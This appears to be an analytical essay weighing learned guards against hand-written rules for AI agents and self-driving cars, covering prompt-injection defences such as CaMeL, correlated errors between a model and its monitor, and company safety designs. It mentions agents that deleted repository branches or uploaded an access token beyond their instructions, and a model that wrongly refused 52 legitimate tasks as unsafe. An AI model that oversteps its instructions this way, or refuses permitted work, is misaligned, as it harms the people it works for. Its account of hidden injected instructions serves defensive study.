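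Setting the limit at $100 does depend on knowledge, including how far the firm trusts the model. Better models may well justify higher limits or fewer approvals. Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent can act without asking. The person whose money is at stake would then change the rule, and the agent's improvement would only be a reason to do so.

A coded speed limit rests partly on legal authority, so a car that predicts traffic better doesn't gain the right to drive faster. But a rule that never lets the car exceed the limit also forbids justified exceptions, such as accelerating briefly to escape a lorry drifting into its lane. Deciding whether an exception is justified takes knowledge of the scene, and a learned driver may eventually judge this better than any list of exceptions. The limit also doesn't help the car choose a safe speed in fog. One compromise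 is to let the learned driver normally choose the speed and to set the hard cap somewhat above the legal limit, where it would rarely block a sensible manoeuvre.

A developer can test a rule by asking whether a model with all the relevant facts would still need it. Such a model wouldn't need the word list, but it would still need the spending limit. It would also need the legal speed limit, though it could handle the exceptions itself.

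### When to remove a rule

Some safety rules encode knowledge that models will eventually surpass, but that doesn't mean firms should remove them now. In Sutton's examples, about 20 years passed between the victories in chess and Go. Change is much faster today, and Martin's assumption about tool calling was out of date within months. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* sensibly recommends that developers question such assumptions often. But rules become outdated at different times, and a firm needs evidence that a particular rule is outdated before removing it.

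Acting too early is also more dangerous in a product than in research. A researcher who abandons built-in knowledge too soon gets a poor benchmark result and can try again next year, but a firm that removes a guard too soon may injure someone. Vercel could reasonably act on five queries, because a bad query to a read-only database mostly wastes time. Five perfect runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level, so they would be useless as evidence for removing an emergency brake. A cautious firm can keep the existing guard in place behind the new model and count how often it still stops something harmful.

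Sutton's examples also concern average performance. A chess program that loses one game in a thousand is superb, and that loss matters no more than any other. But a few failures may cause almost all the damage from an AI product. In an example with invented figures, a shop handles a million refund requests a year, and a coded limit sends 2% of them to an employee at a cost of $3 each, or $60,000 a year. Without the limit, the model would wrongly pay a large refund on one request in 100,000, losing $500 each time, or $5,000 a year. On average, removing the limit saves $55,000 a year.

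That calculation assumes that next year's requests will resemble last year's. Its average error rate was accurate for ordinary customers, but it doesn't apply to someone who is looking for errors. Suppose someone finds wording that reliably gets a $5,000 refund and uses it 1,000 times before the shop notices. The shop would lose $5 million. With the $100 limit, it would lose at most $100,000, and a cap on the daily total could reduce the loss further.

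Attackers adapt to learned guards. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor trained on about 200,000 examples and put into service on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, a monitoring system found threats getting past it. The researchers studied six of them, including three new ways of disguising a request and three kinds of harmful content that the guard didn't yet cover. They then trained the guard on one threat after another, producing six further versions.

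This partly favours learning, since a word list would also have needed updating and might have done worse at first. Chess and Go also involve opponents, and self-play prepared learned systems well for them. A firm can similarly train a guard against simulated attackers. But a disguised request can only fool a guard that interprets the request. A payment limit checks the amount, which stays the same however the request is worded.

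### The case for learned guards

Fixed rules also fail, sometimes severely, which gives defenders of learned guards a better argument than the claim that models need no guards at all. The airline baggage check described earlier was wrong nearly every time it fired. Many harmful actions are also hard to anticipate when writing rules. In one incident Anthropic logged with its own agents, an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A rule could forbid either action once somebody had thought of it, but users often want a branch deleted. A capable model can consider the user's request and recognise a problem that nobody wrote down.

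There is good evidence that this works. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the classifier caught far more of them than the human testers did. According to the website Hyrax, its performance also stayed flat over a session while theirs declined. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, although those customers may have been more productive anyway. Even Waymo, which is known for separate safety checks, uses AI in the validation layer that checks its driving model rather than insisting on hand-written checks throughout.

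A system can also learn guardrails from past accidents. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 of these to a coding agent, and three reviewers assessed 300 runs. The guardrails had a large net benefit. They prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs, and in 100 of those the agent still completed all its harmless work. They had adverse effects in 32 runs, mostly by stopping harmless work, but in seven they introduced abnormal behaviour the unguarded agent hadn't shown. Hand-written rules might have done as well, but somebody would have had to study the accidents and write the rules.

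This reply succeeds for harms that depend on context. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which tested ways of enforcing rules in a simulated society of agents, similarly recommends enforcing definite rules where agents interact and leaving harms that depend on interpretation to the model's own alignment and to monitoring. A learned guard is a weaker replacement for a definite rule, partly because it may make the same mistakes as the model it monitors.

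### Correlated errors

Two checks are most useful when they fail on different cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, analyse two models that judge the same claims, and their formula also applies to a model and its guard. Consider all the situations in which a harmful action is possible. Let p₁ be the fraction in which the main model proposes the action, p₂ the fraction in which the guard would approve it, and ρ the correlation between these errors, which is zero if they are unrelated. The fraction in which the harm gets through is

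p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the main model errs in 10% of situations and the guard in 5%, and their errors are unrelated, both will err in 0.5% of situations. If the guard erred only when the main model did, both would err in 5% of situations, and the guard would stop only half of the harmful proposals. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the answers of the models they tested. At that correlation, harm gets through in about 2.1% of situations. The guard is still worth having because it stops nearly 80% of the harmful proposals, but multiplying the two error rates would underestimate the remaining harm by a factor of four.

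The underestimate gets worse as models improve. This table gives both models the same error rate and keeps the correlation at 0.25.

| Error rate of each model | Harms per million situations if errors are unrelated | Harms per million at a correlation of 0.25 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 32,500 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 2,575 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 251 | 251 |

Because the two models' errors are correlated, making both models 100 times more accurate would cut joint failures only about 130-fold, not 10,000-fold, as it would if their errors were unrelated.

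The available evidence suggests that models' errors become more correlated as the models get better. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models in one set of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. These models are now old, but nothing in the trend suggests that newer models' errors would be more independent.

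Adding more guards of the same kind helps less than it appears to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge 1,000 items and estimated that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Some of those items may have had debatable reference answers, which would make the models' errors look more closely related than they are.

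A firm might try to solve the problem by buying its guard from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers called probes that read each model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models also mattered, and a more independent guard is little use if it makes more mistakes. The experiment used factual claims, so the figures for dangerous actions could be quite different.

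Firms can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They can give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", in separate questions. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the test misses the error because their answers are consistent.

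A correct coded limit has an error rate of zero for the one condition it tests. With p₂ = 0, both terms of the formula are zero, so the correlation and the main model's error rate no longer matter. The $100 limit blocks a $140 refund even if every language model would approve it. Code loses this advantage if it depends on the model it is meant to check, as a braking rule does when it relies on the car's learned perception. If a model drafts the rule, the rule can also repeat that model's misunderstanding of the policy.

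## What the checks cost in measured performance

Firms that want to drop a check often argue that it makes the product perform worse. Benchmarks can test this, and the results vary widely. One guard prevented an agent from completing half of the tasks it could otherwise complete, while another helped a driving system finish more routes.

Some simple arithmetic explains much of this variation. Let S be the share of tasks a product completes without the check, r the share of its failures that the check turns into successes, and b the share of its successes that the check spoils. Adding the check changes the success rate by

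r(1 − S) − bS.

The same check can raise a weak product's score and lower a strong one's, because the strong product has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil. For example, a hypothetical check that rescues 40% of failures and spoils 5% of successes raises the success rate by 17.5 percentage points if the rate without the check (S) is 50%, but lowers it by nearly three points if S is 95%. A guard against attacks usually has nothing to rescue on a benchmark that contains no attacks, so it can only lower the score.

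### CaMeL

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published a defence called CaMeL in 2025. It uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary code that runs a program line by line. The following example shows how CaMeL handles a user's request to send Julie a summary of the meeting notes.

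1. A planning model reads only trusted text, namely the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to Julie.
2. The interpreter runs the program and stores the notes in a variable. The planning model never sees them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where every value came from. Before each tool call it checks a policy, for example that private data may go only to people with permission to read it.

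An instruction hidden in the notes could distort the summary, but it couldn't add a second email, because the program sends only one. The interpreter, a non-learned component, guarantees this without either model having to detect the attack.

With older models, CaMeL completes far fewer tasks than an undefended agent, although *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes their performance as comparable. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) cites CaMeL's published result with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks when there were no attacks. Undefended GPT-4o completed 83.0% in the paper's own run, so the two figures may not come from identical conditions.

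In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with and without CaMeL. They used teams of agents in which one delegates work to the others, on 112 industrial maintenance tasks and a 97-task team version of AgentDojo.

| Model | Maintenance tasks, without CaMeL | With CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
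| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Fable 5's AgentDojo figures cover only 45 tasks, because it wrongly refused the other 52 as unsafe. The margins of error are mostly between six and ten points, so GPT-5.5's loss of six maintenance tasks could be due to chance. But every model did worse with CaMeL on both benchmarks, and the two strongest lost less on average.

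Most of the failures happened because the planning model has to finish the program before the agent reads any data. If a search result shows that another step is needed, an ordinary agent takes it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that case. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add it to every tool description.

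Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no policies switched on, so their figures measure only how much the fixed plan reduced performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns with the policy checks on, in which CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

CaMeL also uses more computation. *Kairos* (2026) cites it as using about 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens of an ordinary agent. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens on AgentDojo, compared with 2.37 to 2.60 million for two other defences that work outside the model. Token counts can overstate the bill because providers charge less for input tokens they can reuse from earlier calls, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that most input tokens in similar systems could be reused. Long plans also take time. The system in *An AI Agent Execution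 Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026), which plans ahead in a similar way, needed 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 for an undefended agent.

### Newer designs for agents

Several 2026 systems are designed to keep CaMeL's guarantees with less loss of performance. SPIDES (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), developed largely at Microsoft, protects agents that use a web browser. Website operators label parts of their pages as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private. Its guard replaces untrusted and private text with placeholders. The agent can open a placeholder when it needs the contents, but the guard then asks the user to approve later actions that the text could have made unsafe.

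The researchers built 28 linked websites and ran 56 harmless tasks five times with each of five models. Combining their results for two kinds of task gives these completion rates:

| Model | Without a guard | With SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Opus 5.5 scored higher with SPIDES, a non-learned guard, because the guard reduced false blocks by the model provider's own learned safety classifiers. Those classifiers had been blocking responses to documents that contained passwords or phishing messages, even though the tasks were legitimate. SPIDES hid the documents from the main model, so fewer responses triggered the classifiers.

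SPIDES roughly doubled the estimated cost per task, to between $0.37 and $1.42 depending on the model. It also needed an average of 1.84 user approvals per completed task. The researchers approved every request in the harmless tasks, and in the attack tests they assumed an ideal user who could tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Real users would probably do worse than this ideal user, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

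Agents that control a whole computer are a harder case, because the planner has to write a program for a screen it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote branches for many possible situations, such as a cookie banner covering the page. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran.

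According to their abstract, the design retains up to 57% of a large model's performance. This means that the system solved 62 of 109 tasks in at least one of five attempts. The 109 tasks are apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without the defence. On the first attempt, the system solved 31 of them, or 28%. The 19% improvement reported for a small model also counts the best of three attempts. On first attempts, that model solved 51 of the 339 automatically graded tasks with the defence and, judging from its undefended score, about 60 without it. These models are now old, and Foerster and colleagues found that results depended mainly on the quality of the planner, so a current model would probably lose less.

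Other designs give up some of the guarantee. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared its own guard with adapted versions of CaMeL and of Progent, which enforces rules about what each tool may do. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks and stopped all 629 attacks. Progent and SecureClaw each completed 59 tasks, but Progent let 24 attacks through and SecureClaw four. SecureClaw's designers had an interest in that result, but *AgentSys* also measured a completion rate of about 30% for CaMeL, using the small model GPT-4o-mini. *Kairos* saves computation by settling most decisions with a coded policy and using a model only for the rest. This added 17.7% to the tokens used on harmless runs.

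A designer can also relax the rule at chosen points. *The LLMbda Calculus* gives the example of an agent that reads an email and tags its reply with a category. The category depends on untrusted text, so a strict policy would block the reply. If the code accepts only categories from a fixed list of n, an attacker can influence the agent by at most log₂ n bits, or three bits for a list of eight. The paper's agent, which allows explicit exceptions of this kind, reportedly stopped nearly all attacks and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent.

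Learned guards can reduce performance just as much. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an AgentDojo result in which false alarms from an injection detector cut GPT-4o's completed tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues got a better result by having a model remove suspicious text from tool outputs. Their agent completed 74.1% of tasks and no attacks succeeded, but they warn that the attacks in these benchmarks are weak.

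### Constrained decoding

Firms also say that forcing a model to write in a fixed format makes it reason less well. The JSON-only decoders described earlier use a method called constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every format-breaking token to zero and rescales the rest. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability of an allowed token is

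p(t) ÷ (sum of p over A).

If the model gives "42" a probability of 6%, "45" a probability of 4%, and "about" nearly all the rest, a rule that requires a number raises the first two to 60% and 40%. The output is now certain to be a number, but the decoder has to choose between two tokens that had low probabilities, and the model can't write out any working first.

The 2024 paper *Let Me Speak Freely?*, by Tam, Wu and colleagues, tested several models on reasoning tasks such as school mathematics problems and joining the last letters of words. Accuracy fell when the models had to answer in a structured format, and it generally fell further with stricter formats. But structured output improved accuracy on some classification tasks.

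Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't help. A developer can fix this by putting the reasoning field first, without loosening the format.

Later in 2024, .txt, a constrained-decoding software company, published a reply called *Say What You Mean*. The company objected that the paper had used different prompts for the structured and unstructured tests and had treated several ways of requesting a format as equivalent. When .txt reran three of the reasoning tasks on a small Llama model with better-matched prompts, structured output did slightly better on all three. The largest gain was from 73% to 77%.

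JSONSchemaBench, which Geng, Cooper and colleagues released in 2025, tested six constrained-decoding systems on about 10,000 formats taken from real software. The systems differed widely in how many formats they could handle. In a separate test of answer quality, constrained decoding improved accuracy by up to about 4%, including on school mathematics. Some of the researchers work on one of the tested systems, so they too had a stake in the result.

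On balance, this evidence favours the replies. A badly designed format can harm reasoning, but the constraint itself seems to do little harm when the model can reason before it answers. These experiments mostly used models that are small or now old. They also tested mathematics and word puzzles, which don't show how a format affects a long agent task.

### Braking rules for a learned driver

A check can improve the score more easily in driving, because the accidents it prevents would also end or spoil the trip. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) attached five hand-written rules to TransFuser v6, an end-to-end driving model, without retraining it. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed.

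Each rule sets a limit on a control. On the scale for speed, −1 is full braking and 1 is full throttle. For a red light, the guard first calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop in time,

v = √(2ad),

where a is the braking rate and d is the distance to the stop line. With 20 metres left and braking at 4 m/s², this is about 12.6 m/s. If the car is doing 15 m/s, it is 2.4 m/s too fast. The rule divides the excess by a fixed constant, say 5 m/s, to get a limit of −0.47. If the network proposes a throttle of 0.3, the guard brakes at −0.47 instead. If the network is already braking at −0.8, the guard leaves the command alone.

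The researchers ran 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, repeating each route three times. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard, but one shows it with familiar objects and the other with unfamiliar ones.

| | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, with guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
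| Driving Score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

With the guard, pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. The car also drove more slowly and ran out of time more often. The researchers ran only the guarded version themselves and took the unguarded figures from a public leaderboard, so differences in set-up could explain part of the change.

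Patiño Idarraga and colleagues think the guard helped on unfamiliar routes because it acts when the driver is about to err. The formula at the start of this section suggests a simpler explanation. A guard that turned 47% of failures into successes and 4.4% of successes into failures, at the same rates everywhere, would produce both changes in the table, because the familiar routes had fewer failures to prevent. The same rates also predict the result on Bench2Drive, a separate benchmark where the driver completed 99.0% of routes without the guard. The predicted figure with the guard is 95.1% and the measured one was 94.8%, though such a close match is probably partly luck.

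The rules rely partly on the network's own detections, so they miss some of what it misses. They also use radar to detect solid objects of any kind. In one test, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and was accelerating toward it when the guard intervened.

### A fallback that can steer

The guard described above can only slow the car or limit its steering. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) tested a fallback that plans its own route. As in the Simplex architecture, a monitor hands over control when it rates the learned driver's plan as too risky, but the design includes no proof that the fallback can keep the car safe.

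In 160 simulated encounters with a car or ambulance running a red light, an older learned driver, TransFuser++, hit the other vehicle 48 times. With the fallback, it did so five times. But in seven other runs the car swerved away and hit a tree or fence, because the fallback had planned a sharper turn than the car could make. Counting these, collisions fell from 48 to 12.

Without a fallback, the newer TransFuser v6 had eight collisions on the same tests. Using a better model reduced collisions more than adding hand-written rules to an old one, as the bitter lesson would predict. The fallback also ran slower than real time and received some perfect information from the simulator, so a real version might do worse. But the simpler braking rules helped TransFuser v6 on unfamiliar routes, so even the better model made mistakes that a rule could catch. Braking proved a safer way to catch them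 than steering.

### How benchmarks score guards

A benchmark that counts only completed tasks gives every failure the same weight. At the rates estimated above, the braking guard lowers the success rate of any driver that already completes more than about 91% of routes, so it will look worse as learned drivers improve. But the guard may cause timeouts on some routes while preventing injuries to pedestrians on others.

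Driving Score, one of the two measures in the table above, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. If a collision multiplies the score by 0.6 (an invented figure), a car that hits something and finishes the route scores 60, while one that stops safely halfway and stays there scores 50. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues propose that benchmarks treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. The proposal benefits them because the guard they built stops often, but it is sensible. Benchmarks should still report the stops, because a car that blocks a junction also causes problems.

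In an open-loop driving test, software scores the system's plan by its distance from the path a human driver took in a recording. Guan and colleagues warn that such scores provide little evidence of safety. The system never drives the car, so no collision can happen and a guard gets no credit for preventing one. It may even lose points for braking where the human didn't.

Whether a check helps an agent overall depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do. In figures collected by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, undefended GPT-4o completed 50.0% of tasks under attack, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, it completed 54.5% and no attacks succeeded. When there were no attacks, however, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 29 percentage points. Judged by completed tasks alone, CaMeL would be worth using only if at least 87% of tasks were under attack.

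The comparison changes when the damage from attacks is included. If 1% of tasks are under attack, then per 100 tasks an undefended agent completes about 29 more than CaMeL but suffers about 0.58 successful attacks. CaMeL is the better choice if one successful attack does more harm than about 50 completed tasks do good. That could easily be true of an agent with access to a company's bank account, but probably not of one that looks up restaurant opening hours.

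This calculation requires a realistic rate of successful attacks, and benchmarks may not provide one. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the defence had no measurable benefit for that model. They caution that the attacks may have been too weak, and cite a large public competition in which people who adapted their attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested.

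Research on guards often doesn't fully measure how much they reduce performance in ordinary use. *The Price of Safety* found this gap in most papers on protecting agents' memory, though they report how many attacks a defence stops. A firm reading those papers can't tell whether the guard would spoil too much of its work.

Benchmarks can also reward an agent for ignoring its instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues found 29 maintenance tasks that no agent could complete as written, for example because the database held no records for the requested dates. The language model that graded the answers might give a higher score to an agent that tried something else than to one that said the task was impossible. The researchers excluded those tasks from their main results. If they had kept them, a check that stopped the agent from using the wrong dates could have lowered its score.

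## Driving: which checks were removed and which were kept

Researchers can run the same learned driver in a simulator with and without braking rules, but outsiders can't do that with commercial cars. The companies that build these cars have made very different choices about what should check a learned driver. The table compares four designs, as far as public information allows.

| Company | What the learned driver replaced | What still checks it | Reason the company gives |
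|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | More than 300,000 lines of C++ code | The human driver in customers' cars, emergency braking, and other checks it hasn't described | Human values are hard to write as code |
| Wayve | Nothing, since Wayve began with a learned driver | A "safety expert sub-system" of unknown design | One model adapts more easily to new cities |
| Waymo | Many small, specialised models | A separate validation layer that itself uses AI | End-to-end systems alone fall short of its safety standard |
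| Nvidia, with Mercedes-Benz | Little, since a classical driving system stays in the car | An evaluator that can hand control to the classical system | Engineers can't verify an end-to-end system part by part |

### Tesla

In a 2023 livestream, Elon Musk said the "explicit control stack" of version 11 had 300,000 lines of code. Kothari reports that it included code for recognizing when the car was at a roundabout.

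Code like this is mostly driving logic that helps the car choose a gap or a lane, so removing it is quite different from removing an interlock. Some of the old code must also have worked as a safety check, since stopping at a red light is part of driving and also prevents crashes. Tesla hasn't published how many of the 300,000 lines did each job, so the line count is a poor measure of how much protection the company removed.

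In version 12, which reached customers in 2024, a single neural network turns camera images into steering, acceleration and braking. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe training such systems in two stages. The network first learns to predict what human drivers did in recorded situations. It is then trained on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, with rewards for safe and smooth driving. Version 14 is about 30 times the size of version 12 and also uses microphones to help detect sirens.

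Tesla moved some rules from the code into the training. Musk said that Tesla had trained the car to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it. Ordinary drivers roll through stop signs, and a network that copies them will learn to do the same, so Tesla had to counteract its own data. This training doesn't guarantee a full stop, as the livestream showed.

Some checks on the driving network remain. Tesla describes Full Self-Driving as a Level 2 system, so a person must watch the road at all times and take over when needed. Its cars also keep their separate automatic emergency braking. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility, names two more components. One is a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver. The other is an update called "Vision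 Failsafe Ranker". The letter doesn't explain how either works, so they could be hand-written, learned or a mixture. NHTSA is investigating whether the degradation detector failed in nine crashes.

Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads AI at Tesla, explained the change by saying that the old modular approach was "so much easier to debug", but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI.

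If a delivery van blocks a narrow street and the only way past is over the centre line, a programmer has to decide how long the car should wait, how much clear road it needs and how far it may inconvenience an oncoming cyclist. People make these judgements without putting numbers on them, and a network can learn from what they do. Even Waymo accepts much of this. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can simply list the variables that make a good driver.

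This is a good reason to replace driving logic but a weak reason to drop a rule against entering a junction on red. The law has long forbidden it, and the rule takes very little code once the car knows which light applies to its lane and what colour it is. The hard part is perceiving the light correctly, which a learned driving system also has to do.

### Wayve

Wayve, founded in 2017, trained a single model for the whole driving task and had no large body of driving code to delete. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, contrasts the company with the classical approach, in which engineers split driving into parts and build most of them by hand.

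It is unclear what Wayve has added since, and its diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" that it doesn't explain. Wayve has also described an "Emergency Reflex subsystem", which may be the same thing. The company uses simulation to enrich that subsystem's "latent representations", the internal features that a network learns, so the subsystem is probably learned too.

Wayve adds that the reflex subsystem could use other types of sensor. That could make it a useful check even if it contains no hand-written rules. Volvo's independent emergency braking would similarly have probably been a useful check in the Uber crash. Timothy Lee of Understanding AI expects Wayve to need more parts that engineers can test separately as it gets closer to a commercial product.

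### Waymo's validation layer

Tesla's supporters often give an outdated description of Waymo's software as a clunky collection of hand-written rules. Waymo once relied on many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for recognising when a light turned green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, calls this arrangement "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. Here the upkeep argument applies to learned components, so a firm that replaces its rules with a collection of models may still have a maintenance problem.

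Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes the newer design. A fast network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). A slower model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a trajectory (the path and speed the car should follow). Training adjusts all three networks based on errors in the final result, so the system is end-to-end in the sense used here.

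The networks also output explicit objects and road features, which a separate program can use to check the proposed trajectory. A steering angle alone doesn't show whether the network detected a cyclist. But if the network also outputs that a cyclist is eight metres ahead and one metre to the right, the program can calculate how close the trajectory would come.

Waymo's validation layer checks every trajectory against hard physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. The August article calls this layer "AI-based" and "non-negotiable" for driverless service at scale. Its techniques include reinforcement learning and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI".

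People specified the limits in Waymo's layer, but training seems to have shaped at least part of how the layer applies them. It is best described as a learned guard that enforces some hand-written limits. How much the hand-written part can guarantee depends on the limit:

| Limit | What the check needs to know | Where that could come from |
|---|---|---|
| The tyres must be able to hold the road | The trajectory and the grip of the surface | Mostly the trajectory itself |
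| The car must stay within the speed limit | The trajectory and the limit | The trajectory and a stored map |
| The car must stop at a red light | Which light applies, and its colour | A map and learned perception |
| The car must not hit anyone | Where people are and where they will go | Learned perception and prediction |

For the first row, a few lines of code could reject an impossible trajectory without any information about other traffic. A car that follows a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 15 metres a second on a bend of 20-metre radius, that is about 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. The code for the last row would depend on learned components for nearly everything it needs, even if it were written perfectly.

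Whether the layer's learned parts can override its explicit limits is just as important. The limits always apply if those parts can only add rejections, but if they can also exempt a particular scene from a limit, the limits hold only when the exemptions are right. Waymo calls the layer a "hard backstop" but doesn't say whether the learned parts can override the limits, or what the car does after a rejection.

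The validation layer may also not be fully independent of the network it checks. According to the December article, the network that proposes trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies heavily on those signals, it could make the same mistakes as the network, and these correlated errors would make the check less valuable.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, defends the design in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, saying Waymo found that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has tried such systems. In 2024 it published EMMA, a research model that turned camera images directly into driving outputs, and reported that the model had poor spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. Those faults are good reasons to add lidar and a faster network,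 but they don't by themselves show that the validation layer is necessary.

Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry and regulators to adopt also favour Waymo, whose biggest advantage is its long head start in testing and driving data. A rival with a newer system would have more to prove. This is a reason to ask for evidence beyond Waymo's own claims, though Waymo runs the layer in its own cars and pays for the extra computing and engineering.

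### Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz

Nvidia's design keeps the most hand-written structure of the four. It is meant for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a human driver supervises. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how it works:

1. Alpamayo, an end-to-end model with about 10 billion parameters, turns sensor data into steering and braking.
2. A classical driving system runs beside it as a "deterministic guardrail".
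3. A component called the Policy & Safety Evaluator monitors confidence in real time.
4. If confidence drops, the evaluator switches control to the classical system.

This resembles the Simplex architecture, but the switch to the fallback depends on the model's confidence, not on whether the fallback could still prevent a crash. It therefore misses dangerous actions that the model proposes confidently. Suppose the learned driver proposes 100 dangerous actions and its confidence drops in 90 of them (invented figures). The other ten go ahead because its confidence stays high, for example when it mistakes a painted wall for open road.

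The test may be stricter than this. The evaluator's name suggests that it also judges the plan's safety, and Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes Alpamayo as working with "independent safety checks". The classical fallback may also use machine learning. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that the parts of a traditional driving system often combine machine learning with other methods, so the fallback could have a hand-written planner that depends on a trained detector.

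Nvidia's caution is mainly about verification. When it announced its safety programme in March 2025, Nvidia quoted its lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, Marco Pavone, as saying that end-to-end development rules out "traditional compositional design and verification". In the traditional method, engineers specify what each part must do, verify the parts one by one and then reason about the combination. Joint training undermines this because the parts adapt to one another, and retraining can change what every part does. Engineers can still use the traditional method to check a classical driving system kept in the car alongside the learned one.

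Running two systems costs more in upkeep and computing. Nvidia sells the computers that both would run on, so it has less reason than a carmaker to mind the extra computing cost.

### Tesla's traffic violations

Hand-written rules ought to help most with red lights and wrong-way driving, because the law there is definite. On 7 October, NHTSA (2025) opened a preliminary evaluation into whether Full Self-Driving breaks traffic laws, covering about 2.9 million Teslas. The 58 initial reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

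In most of the reports, the car either entered a junction against a red light or moved into an opposing lane, sometimes across double yellow lines or past wrong-way signs. Six of the red-light cases were crashes that Tesla had reported to NHTSA, and in at least some of them the car had first come to a complete stop. NHTSA found several red-light incidents at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable error. Tesla has since taken some action to fix the problem there.

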